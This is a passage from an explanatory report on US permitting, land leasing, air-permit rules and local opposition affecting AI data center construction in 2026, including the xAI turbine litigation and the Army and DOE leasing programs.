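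Those limits remove the greatest legal risk for developers, that a judge would stop a half-finished project. In March 2026 a Republican congressman proposed similar limits in the Protect American AI Act. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* says that more than 100 organizations mobilized against the bill within 24 hours, and the bill made no progress. Nine months later Congress gave much the same protection to all kinds of projects.

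Existing projects benefit quickly because the 150-day limit applies to any lawsuit filed since the signing. The rule about public comments applies only to projects with a comment period after 3 December. An agency that skips the comment period to save time may therefore lose the rule's protection and face more potential challengers.

BAAJA also creates categorical exclusions for putting better wires on existing power lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines, according to the R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the law requires new data centers to plan to pay for the generation and transmission they need or build their own power sources. Companies that build their own gas plants will need air permits, which the NEPA reforms do not speed up.

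### Pollution limits still apply

NEPA tells agencies to study harm, while other environmental laws limit the harm itself. A project that escapes NEPA must still obey them, and their emergency exemptions are much narrower:

| Law | Main duty | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, state plans | Get a permit before building a significant source of pollution | If the president finds an energy emergency, a governor can suspend parts of the state's plan for up to 120 days |
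| Clean Air Act, toxic pollutants | Meet federal limits | The president can exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security requires it |
| Clean Water Act | Get a permit to fill wetlands or discharge pollutants | The Army Corps can process a wetland permit faster in an emergency |
| Endangered Species Act | Federal agencies must not jeopardize a protected species | A committee of senior officials can grant an exemption, and must do so if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security |

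DOE's emergency electricity orders can also excuse a plant from pollution limits, but only temporarily, so a company that wants to run a new gas plant for years will need a normal air permit.

### Air permits for gas turbines

State or local agencies issue most air permits, under a federal program called New Source Review. A large source needs a "major" permit, which requires the best available pollution controls and can take a year or more. Smaller sources can use a simpler state process. In areas with clean air, the threshold for a major permit is 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the equipment. The threshold is lower in areas with polluted air.

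Suppose a campus has 100 MW of turbines that run all year and emit one pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. They would emit 438 tons a year, and the campus would need a major permit. Catalysts that remove 90% of the nitrogen oxides would cut emissions to about 44 tons, and the simpler process may then be enough. With the same catalysts, 1,000 MW of turbines would emit 438 tons, so the major permit will be hard to avoid for a gigawatt campus.

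Regulators have limited experience with data centers that generate all their own power. In November 2025, Virginia had more than 660 data centers but only 184 of these preconstruction permits for them, and the vast majority of the permits covered backup diesel engines.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made it easier for developers to start building before they have a permit. It traditionally held that they could not even lay foundations for a new source of pollution. In September 2025 it said that work could begin on parts of a facility that do not emit pollution, and it promised a regulation to confirm this. If the permit takes 12 months and the buildings take 24, a developer who starts both at once could save a year. The developer would lose money if the agency rejected the turbines, and states can keep stricter rules.

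EPA has not exempted the turbines themselves. New standards in January 2026 relaxed the limits for temporary turbines but clarified that mounting a turbine on a trailer does not exempt it from permit rules.

### How xAI built first

xAI was able to build its first Colossus cluster in 122 days partly because it took over an empty appliance factory in Memphis in 2024, which saved most of the normal construction time. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW.

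The turbines had no air permits. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The company applied for a permit in January 2025, and the county approved 15 turbines that July. At that speed, waiting for the permit would have delayed the extra electricity by about six months. The exemption did not involve any federal emergency power.

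The company, now part of SpaceX, used the same approach for Colossus 2. It put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and state regulators again treated the first ones as temporary. In March 2026 they approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, arguing that the company had illegally installed and operated dozens of turbines. The facility allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. That would be at least 20 times the threshold for a major permit.

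In June the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's air permit suit against xAI and dismiss it, claiming that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The judge refused in October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

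On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the NAACP's turbine lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. Southaven residents have filed a separate lawsuit over noise.

The company might not regret its decision even if it lost in court. Civil penalties under the Clean Air Act can reach about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45 million a year. If each of two dozen turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be more than $1 billion a year, though courts usually impose far less. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on a campus may accept that risk to start training models six months earlier. An order to shut down the turbines would hurt the company more than a fine, because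 its computers would lose power. While the turbines run, people living nearby are exposed to the pollution.

### Do exemptions save time after the lawsuits?

Lawsuits can cancel out the time saved by a rushed approval. Joule Post cites a study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, of solar and wind projects that needed full impact statements. Nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects ended up in court. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, while the others took 38. The lawsuits probably don't explain all of that 15-month gap, since opponents are more likely to sue over large and controversial projects, which can take longer anyway.

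The Breakthrough Institute, which favors permitting reform, found that agencies won 71% of appeals court cases over energy projects, but that the cases added an average of 3.9 years. That figure probably overstates the delay, because it covers the time from the end of the review to the end of the appeal, and developers can often build while a case continues. Even before BAAJA, courts sometimes left a flawed approval in place, and injunctions were fairly uncommon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

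The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports strong regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay and that up to 98% of federal decisions avoid an impact statement. This argument is convincing for the average project but applies less to the interstate pipelines and long power lines that large AI campuses may need, which are much more likely to require an impact statement.

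The gain also depends on what else the campus is waiting for. Suppose its transformers arrive in month 30 and construction takes 24 months but can't begin until the review ends:

| Review needed | Opening with ordinary review | Opening with emergency review | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |
| Assessment: 12 months, or 2 weeks in an emergency | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months |
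| Impact statement: 26 months, or 4 weeks in an emergency | Month 50 | Month 30 | 20 months |

Suppose that, under the rules before BAAJA, a court had canceled the emergency approval in the last row and the agency had to do a full 26-month review. The developer could have kept what it had already built, so the campus would have opened in month 51, only a month later than if the developer had waited for the ordinary review. On timing alone, using the emergency approval was worthwhile even if a court was likely to cancel it. The greater risk was having to pay interest on a half-built campus for more than two years.

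BAAJA removes most of that danger, but it also protects projects that go through an ordinary review. With the paid fast track, a developer could get an impact statement in 12 months and open in month 36. If the agency meets that deadline, the emergency review saves six months instead of 20.

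## Does building on military or other federal land avoid the delays?

A developer building on federal land can skip the search for a site and usually a local zoning vote, but this has not yet produced a data center faster than building on private land. The government has to choose a tenant, negotiate a lease and usually complete an environmental review before construction starts, and the developer still has to find electricity. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a commercial AI data center running under any of the federal leasing programs. Only the project at a former uranium plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, had visible site work, and much of that campus may end up on private farmland next door.

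### How the leases work

The Army and the Air Force lease land under section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code. The section covers "non-excess" property, meaning land that a military department wants to keep but does not currently need. A lease normally lasts up to five years, but the head of the department can approve a longer one that promotes the national defense or the public interest. The department must usually hold a competition, and the tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. The government still owns the land, and the tenant pays for and owns the data center.

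According to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, the Army prefers payment in kind, such as new infrastructure on the base, electricity or computing power, and lets the developer sell any leftover capacity. The Air Force wants cash for its Alaskan sites. Analysts told CoStar that in-kind payments make a project's income harder to predict, and that rent increases have pushed earlier projects on leased land into financial trouble. Under Section 2667, the government can also revoke a lease at any time unless the department agrees to omit that condition, and few banks would lend billions of dollars without that agreement.

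The rent matters much less than these conditions. At a hypothetical $1,000 per acre per year, the 1,384 acres on offer at Fort Bliss, Texas, would cost about $1.4 million a year, or $69 million over 50 years. 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article relaying Financial Times reporting, puts the investment at about $2 billion. At that rent, getting the land free would save the developer only about 3% of the investment.

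DOE has its own law for leasing land at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. The basic term is ten years, renewals can be longer, and the rent can be below market value. Many of these sites are contaminated, so DOE must first get the Environmental Protection Agency or the state to agree that the lease is safe.

### The record since April 2025

President Biden began the federal leasing programs at the end of his term by opening Department of Energy (DOE) and Defense Department land to data centers, as Axios noted. The Trump administration continued the idea, and DOE's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) set a target of starting operation by the end of 2027. DOE then chose four of the 16 sites for development, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Portsmouth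 was not one of the four, but it moved ahead of them in February 2026, when the administration included it in a trade deal with Japan.

The Air Force then offered land at five bases in October 2025. It planned to select tenants in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The Army chose its first two developers in March 2026, but the choice only opened exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army has not announced a signed lease for either site.

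| Program or site | Announced | Size and terms | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE: Savannah River, South Carolina | Proposals invited September 2025 | 1 GW data center, 2 GW of generation, phased lease | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| DOE: Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Proposals invited October 2025 | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | DOE turned the proposals down by August 2026 |
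| DOE: Paducah, Kentucky | Proposals invited November 2025 | 1.8 GW data center on part of a 3,550-acre site | Developers chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| DOE: Idaho National Laboratory | Proposals invited in autumn 2025 | To be set in the lease | Invitation for proposals |
| DOE: Portsmouth, Ohio | February 2026 | 10 GW across federal and private land | Some land cleared; first capacity expected in 2028 |
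| Air Force: bases in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia | October 2025 | At least 100 MW, possibly in phases; up to 50 years | Most Air Force sites without contracts in August 2026 |
| Air Force: three bases in Alaska | April 2026 | 4,700 acres, cash rent | Proposals were due on 29 June 2026 |
| Army: Fort Bliss, Texas | March 2026 | 1,384 acres, 50 years | Carlyle negotiating; first operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
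| Army: Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | March 2026 | 1,201 acres, 50 years | CyrusOne negotiating; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Army: power plants at seven installations | June 2026 | Power plants only | Invitation for proposals |
| Army: nine more installations | November 2026 | Power plant required; 25 years, with a possible extension | Proposals due 18 January 2027 |

The 50-year terms for the Army's first two sites come from Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The status of the Air Force sites as of August comes from 李.

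Twenty months after DOE named its 16 sites, none of them is likely to meet the original target. Portsmouth's developer expects its first capacity in 2028, and construction at Paducah should finish in 2031. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE rejected the proposals it had requested for the Oak Ridge site to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. DOE has not ruled out using the land later.

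Fort Bliss has the most ambitious remaining target date, fiscal 2027, which ends in less than ten months, on 30 September 2027. A small first phase might open by then if the Army signs the lease soon, but a large campus almost certainly will not.

### Has anyone broken ground?

Federal and state officials held a groundbreaking ceremony at Portsmouth on 20 March 2026. The developer, SB Energy, belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI joined the project in August and plans to use the computing capacity. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) describes the development as a six-year construction project.

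Two months after the ceremony, SB Energy asked Ohio for a permit to build on 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland. The company said it would use both federal and private land but had not decided how to divide the 10 GW between them (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). Cleanup of the uranium plant will continue into the next decade, and it is unclear how much of the federal site is ready for construction.

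On the private land, SB Energy changed its plans to avoid a cultural site, which delayed a wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. By November it had cut the area in its application to less than 500 acres (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). The company said it was starting to grade a limited area and expected to begin building the first 800 MW before the end of the year.

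*Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. It is unclear whether that land is federal or private. The ceremony is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone can build on federal land.

Private projects have moved faster over the same period. Meta already had a data center under construction next to Fort Bliss, in northeast El Paso, in July 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Meta announces strategic venture with BlackRock*). SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026) puts the cost of the campus at $14 billion. Elsewhere in Texas, Giga Energy started a 60 MW data center in July 2026 and expects to finish it in less than eight months (Bacudo, 2026, *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*).

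The comparison is a little unfair to the government. A private developer may spend months looking for land before the project becomes public, and projects that fail at that stage rarely make the news. The Portsmouth campus would also be more than 160 times the size of Giga Energy's. But Meta did not need the Army's land to start building in the same area.

### Which delays remain

Choosing a tenant takes most of a year. DOE needed about ten months at Savannah River and eight at Paducah, and selection at Savannah River brought only permission to negotiate. A private developer can sign an option to buy farmland within weeks.

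The next step is usually the NEPA review, which a campus on private land often avoids. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the Air Force decides what review a project needs after the chosen company has developed a preliminary plan, and completes the review before closing the lease. The review therefore can't start until the competition is over. If Fort Bliss needed a one-year environmental assessment and the Army started it right after choosing Carlyle in March 2026, construction could begin in spring 2027, about six months before the planned opening. Executive Order 14318 encourages agencies to use shorter reviews, which would reduce this delay.

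Developers on federal land also need the same air and wetlands permits as they would on private land.

Power remains the largest problem. The Air Force makes tenants obtain and pay for all their own utilities. At Paducah, NextEra Energy plans to build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries for the data center. The power agreement still needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

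Portsmouth needs even more new generation. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SB Energy's filings describe about 9.2 GW of gas plants that nobody has yet financed or built. In mid-November, the developer of a 1.77 GW gas plant at the site was waiting for hearings before Ohio's siting board and had not filed a formal application for its proposed 5 GW plant. Nobody had filed an application for the gas pipeline either. The 10 GW campus needs this power as well as a federal lease, so delays to the plants or the pipeline would probably delay the campus too.

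Contamination can limit where a developer builds and whether it can use the groundwater. The Paducah plant produced enriched uranium until 2013 and has a large plume of polluted groundwater. DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Construction can go ahead on clean parcels in the meantime.

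Water has already caused a dispute at Dugway. The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, which has 134 members, fears that the data center would drain or pollute its only source of water. KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* reports that the tribe expects the site to use 500 MW and discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. The Army has not described the technology it will use, but it has promised an environmental review before work begins and a design that limits the strain on public utilities.

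Building at the old uranium plants could save years because they used huge amounts of electricity and the power lines that served them are still there. SB Energy says the lines at Portsmouth have spare capacity partly because the uranium plant closed, and DOE makes a similar point about Paducah. The old lines help most if the new campus can draw on them before its own power plants are finished. A remote military base lacks this advantage unless it once had a very large electricity customer.

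### Why the Army wants a power plant

The Army's interest shifted during 2026 from data centers to the electricity that could come with them. In March it chose developers for two data centers. In June it asked for power plants at seven installations (Jamison 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). Its 19 November call for proposals covers bases and depots in nine states, from North Carolina to Washington. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together and will accept a power plant alone, but "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered" (notice quoted in Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

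A data center without its own power would compete with the base for electricity from the local utility. A nearby power plant gives the base a backup supply, and the data center's owner pays for most of it. The plant must restore power to the base within an hour of a grid failure and supply it for at least 14 days, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026).

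If a base needs 30 MW and the campus has a 500 MW gas plant, the data center would have to give up at most 6% of the plant's output during a grid failure. This is a small concession for the developer, but the plant must be able to disconnect from the grid and restart without outside help.

It would be hard to meet the requirement with batteries alone, because supplying 30 MW for 14 days takes 10,080 megawatt-hours, the combined capacity of 84 batteries that can each deliver 30 MW for four hours. The Army will consider batteries and solar panels, but most proposals will need gas turbines, fuel cells or another source that can run for two weeks. Two weeks is still well short of the Pentagon's new goal, which will require most bases to be able to operate on their own for at least three months, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*.

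The power plant makes the project more useful to the Army but can delay the data center because the wait for gas turbines is long. A company that already has turbines on order can redirect them to an Army base and may avoid the grid queue. A company without turbines on order would have to find smaller engines or fuel cells, wait years for turbines, or persuade the Army to let the data center open on grid power first.

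The Army also ranks the kinds of data center it wants, with an isolated, hardened site for Top Secret work first and a large commercial site for AI second. A commercial site should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, which means using no more than 15 MW for cooling and other overheads for every 100 MW of computing. Projects must not increase net water use, and the tenant must restore the land before the lease expires. These conditions have a reasonable purpose, but a developer in a hurry would face fewer of them on private land.

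### The case for special zones

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" for AI data center campuses of several gigawatts. The government would use federal land and faster permits to help companies build them, and in return the companies would accept stronger security requirements. Supporters see this as a way to build quickly while protecting advanced AI models from theft.

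The current leasing programs offer land, but the developer has to arrange most permits and all of the power after winning the competition. A zone would save more time if the government finished the environmental review and planned the grid connection before choosing a tenant.

The table compares three sites, using assumed times of 24 months for construction, six months for rezoning private land, nine months for a federal competition, and twelve months for an environmental assessment.

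| Site | Construction starts | Building finished | Opening if power arrives in month 24 | Opening if power arrives in month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private farmland | Month 6 | Month 30 | Month 30 | Month 48 |
| Ordinary federal lease | Month 21 | Month 45 | Month 45 | Month 48 |
| Zone with a finished review | Month 9 | Month 33 | Month 33 | Month 48 |

If power arrives at the same time everywhere, building on private farmland is at least as fast as the other two options. A zone has an advantage when it gets power earlier. For example, a zone that got electricity in month 24 would open 15 months before a private campus that had to wait until month 48.

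The government should therefore choose zones mainly for their electricity supply. Former uranium plants and other closed industrial sites are much better candidates than empty desert. The government would have to prepare each zone before it knew who would use it, and its plans can change within a year, as they did at Oak Ridge. Losing some money on an unused zone may still be acceptable if the others open years earlier.

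### Security, public land and private profit

A military base already has fences, guards and distance from its neighbors, which can help protect an AI company's chips and models. But building a data center there brings hundreds or thousands of outside workers close to military operations. The Air Force would handle this by moving its fence, where possible, so that the data center has a separate entrance. That makes construction easier, but the data center loses much of the base's protection.

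The national security case is also weaker for the Air Force than for the Army. The Air Force expects its tenants to serve mainly commercial customers and doesn't guarantee that it will use their data centers. It mainly gets rent and, where the tenant builds a power plant, first claim on the plant's electricity during an outage. The Army wants computing power for its own use, so it can more easily argue that a data center belongs on its land.

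Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, called in November for a pause on data centers on public land. Losing recreation land is a minor concern at Portsmouth and Dugway, which have long been closed to the public, but a more serious one at Oak Ridge, where one parcel DOE offered includes 83 acres of a national historical park.

The objection is strongest for the open land that the Interior Department manages across the West. Land records showed 35 data center-related developments under consideration there, including 17 campuses, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. One proposal near Las Vegas faces legal and environmental scrutiny after an appeals board ruling. WCPO's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) describes the proposal as the first of its kind. If the government owns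 closed industrial sites with spare grid capacity, it has little reason to start with land that people use for hiking or hunting.

Critics also object that using public land would enrich private companies. Charging fair rent addresses part of this objection, but tax breaks may be worth much more than cheap land. SB Energy would owe no property tax on DOE's land at Portsmouth. Under draft terms published by Pike County (2026), the company would also get a 15-year property tax exemption on up to 17 data center buildings and would instead pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion. All but $120 million of that depends on how many buildings it completes.

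## Can states, towns and residents stop a project that Washington wants?

States and towns can usually stop a data center on private land, because no federal law gives the developer a general right to build there. On federal land, a city's zoning vote has much less force, but the state still controls much of the water, electricity and permitting that a data center needs. Opponents have used these powers more often as public opinion has turned against data centers. By summer 2026, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. By then, the governors of New York, a Democrat, and Texas, a Republican, had paused large projects.

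### How strong the opposition is

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July for *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). It found that 61% opposed new local data centers, up from 49% in February and March, and only 14% were in favor. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed, and people under 30 were the most opposed age group.

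Other polls show higher opposition. Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed in early March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg's figure was still 49% then. The difference probably comes from the answer options. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents in the summer chose "neither support nor oppose", while nearly all of Gallup's respondents took a side. The trend within a single poll is more informative. Heatmap, a news and research company, measured 42% opposition in August 2025 and 71% nine months later, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (2026). By August 2026 it had reached 75% of registered voters, TechRadar (2026) reports.

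Pollsters disagree about the cause. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First, which ran a survey with the think tank ITIF (2026), thinks people are expressing growing concern about AI in general. Annenberg's results don't fit that explanation very well. Between its two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while expectations about AI's effect on the country barely moved. Heavy users of AI were also about as opposed as people who never use it. General worry about AI may explain why opposition is high, but something else must have increased it in 2026.

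Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). Developers can't win over the other 92% by installing quieter fans. Most of them will never attend a zoning hearing in another county, but they do vote for governors and senators.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

The most widely cited counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs. The table uses the project's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025) and *Q1 2026* (2026), its later figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and its total for 2025 from Fortune (2026).

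| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The number of projects fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026 but was still more than double that of a year earlier. The average project also shrank, which suggests that opponents now fight ordinary data centers as well as the largest ones.

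These totals overstate how much computing capacity the country has lost. They count a project that is three months late the same as a canceled one, and the dollar values come from announcements, some of which would never have led to construction. The headline *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) doesn't mention delays. Cancellations are a more reliable measure. Fortune counts six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 projects in that quarter were probably delayed rather than canceled. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check the totals.

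A project that meets local opposition has roughly a 50% chance of cancellation, according to Spotlight PA (2026), though the opposition may not cause every cancellation. The analytics firm Currence expected perhaps half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 to be late, and *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) names trouble getting electricity as a big reason, alongside resistance. A developer facing both problems may blame whichever is more convenient.

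### Moratoriums and elections

A moratorium is a temporary ban that gives officials time to write rules. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. New York then adopted the first by executive action, pausing new hyperscale data centers for a year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections until regulators had audited every project. The Texas pause matters more than dozens of county bans because many large customers are waiting to connect to that grid.

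Many local governments now act before anyone has applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, gives several examples:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although it had no specific proposal.

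Local officials can also change their minds. In Imperial County, California, the supervisors cleared the way for what would be the state's largest data center, then declared a 45-day moratorium, according to SEJ's *Local Leaders Challenge Planned Biggest Data Center In California*. Residents may be able to overrule officials who won't reconsider. Opponents in Box Elder County, Utah, have been campaigning for a referendum on their commissioners' approval of the Stratos data center (WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*). But a vote may not stop construction, which began on one project weeks after residents had voted against it, according to Fortune.

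The effect on elections is less clear. Fortune (2025) credits opposition to data centers with helping Democrats win in Virginia and Georgia in November 2025. Data Center Watch finds little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, though it counts 17 data center ballot measures that advanced in 2026, on matters such as zoning, noise and whether voters must approve new projects. In November 2026, Alaska voters elected a governor who had campaigned for a moratorium.

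### Why residents object, and what supporters reply

Electricity bills are the most common complaint. In Heatmap's survey, 53% of people blamed data centers for rising power costs, up from 28% nine months earlier. The objection is reasonable where a utility spreads the cost of new lines across all its customers, but much weaker where the data center pays for them.

Water is mostly a local problem. American data centers use an estimated 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and could use 110 billion by 2030, as Cook reports. Current use is only about 0.1% of what public water systems supply nationally, but that figure doesn't show the effect on a town whose only aquifer is already falling.

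Noise from a data center falls with distance. According to North Dakota State University, the noise at homes a few hundred feet from data centers in Northern Virginia is 55 to 60 decibels, like an air conditioner running constantly in the yard. At 800 feet it is about 50 to 55 decibels, which is normal for a city. The countryside at night is only 30 to 35 decibels, and neighbors of a data center in Williston, North Dakota, sued over the added noise. At half a mile, the wind usually drowns out the sound. A developer with enough land can solve most of the noise problem by building farther from homes, but this takes more farmland.

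Secrecy makes these disputes worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project only when it is nearly settled. Some states have begun to restrict the practice.

Supporters point first to tax revenue. Data centers paid Loudoun County, Virginia, more than $875 million in one year, more than the county's operations budget, according to the Department of Energy. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, revenue connected with a data center helped fund bonuses of more than $50,000 for teachers. But a county that grants a long tax exemption gives up much of the revenue that makes a data center attractive.

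The argument that data centers create jobs is weaker. The department credits the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, but that number includes suppliers and construction. The state's legislative auditors found that most of the economic benefit came from construction. The developer of Project Aaka, a proposed 3 GW campus in Alaska, expects up to 1,500 construction jobs but only about 60 permanent ones.

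Supporters also argue that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead of China in AI. President Trump has said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor". The national security argument is serious, but it is not a reason for any particular town to host a campus. The town would live with the noise and the power lines, and almost all of the national harm from its refusal would fall on other places. Towns therefore have reason to refuse unless they are paid or the federal government overrides them.

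### On private land

Zoning is a state power, which states mostly delegate to counties and cities. The president can't cancel a zoning vote by declaring an emergency, and no emergency power over equipment or electricity lets a developer build where a county forbids it. This largely explains why federal permitting reforms have had little effect on ordinary data centers. An analyst told Spotlight PA that most of the permits these projects need are local.

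Congress could change this through preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state and local laws. Congress can write the override into the statute. Courts can also infer one if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law.

Two existing laws show what an override for data centers could look like. A company with a federal certificate for an interstate gas pipeline can take private land by eminent domain, with compensation, and a county can't use zoning to stop it. Under the milder 1996 law on cell towers, local governments keep their zoning power but may not prohibit wireless service, and they must decide on applications within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal. Either model would probably be constitutional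 for data centers, because they clearly take part in interstate commerce.

Congress can't, however, order state or local officials to do the work. The Supreme Court developed this rule against "commandeering" in three main cases:

- In 1992 it struck down a requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it.
- In 1997 it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers.
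- In 2018 it held that Congress could not forbid states to legalize sports betting. It also explained that a law preempts state rules only if it regulates private parties.

Whether a federal override survives in court therefore depends heavily on its wording. Congress could probably allow developers to build data centers that meet certain federal standards, whatever the local zoning code requires, but it could not order county boards to approve them. If a county refused to inspect the wiring or review the drainage plans, a federal agency would have to do it, and no agency currently has the staff to act as a national building department.

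Congress can also offer money on condition that states speed up their permits. States may refuse, and the condition can't be so severe that they have no real choice.

The administration has been cautious about overriding local control. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation preempting many state AI laws, but told them not to preempt state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The NEPA changes that Congress passed in December 2026 limit lawsuits over federal reviews, but they don't help a developer who has lost a county vote. A current bill from Representative Sara Jacobs would strengthen local control by requiring local approval for any data center on a Navy property in San Diego, according to Elmer (2026), in *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*.

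### On federal land

The Supremacy Clause also protects the federal government's own activities. A city can't zone a naval base or make the Navy apply for a building permit unless Congress has agreed. Congress has agreed in some areas, including air and water pollution, where federal facilities must generally follow state rules.

A private tenant on federal land has less protection from state law than the government does. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), a company mining limestone in a national forest with federal approval argued that it did not need a state permit as well. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that states could impose environmental conditions on the mine, though it assumed that federal law would stop a state from deciding what the land should be used for.

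A limit on a data center's turbine emissions is environmental regulation, while a ban on data centers looks like a land-use decision. Noise limits and setbacks are harder to classify, and a developer that relied on immunity from them could spend a year in court over whether it applies. The developer's case would be stronger if the military used the computers itself than if it only collected rent. The parcel's history also matters, because at some bases the state gave up its jurisdiction decades ago, and most state laws passed since then don't apply there.

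The tenant has no general immunity from taxes either. The statute that authorizes the Army and Air Force leases expressly lets state and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the property.

### Eielson Air Force Base

Eielson, near Fairbanks, is one of three Alaskan bases where the Air Force offered land for data centers in April 2026. One of the parcels includes a military recreation area, according to the caption in WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026). Sarah Hollister told the local assembly that her heart sank when she realized one of the parcels was near her family's home in Salcha.

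The Fairbanks North Star Borough, which governs the area, responded on 27 August by asking state and federal lawmakers for a data center moratorium. Of the 25 legislative priorities its assembly adopted, the moratorium was the only one on both the state and federal lists. The request, which lawmakers can decline, covers only state and municipal land as written. KUAC's *In legislative priorities, Fairbanks North Star Borough Assembly doubles up* (2026) reports that the assembly's presiding officer said he had meant to include federal land too and would have the text corrected.

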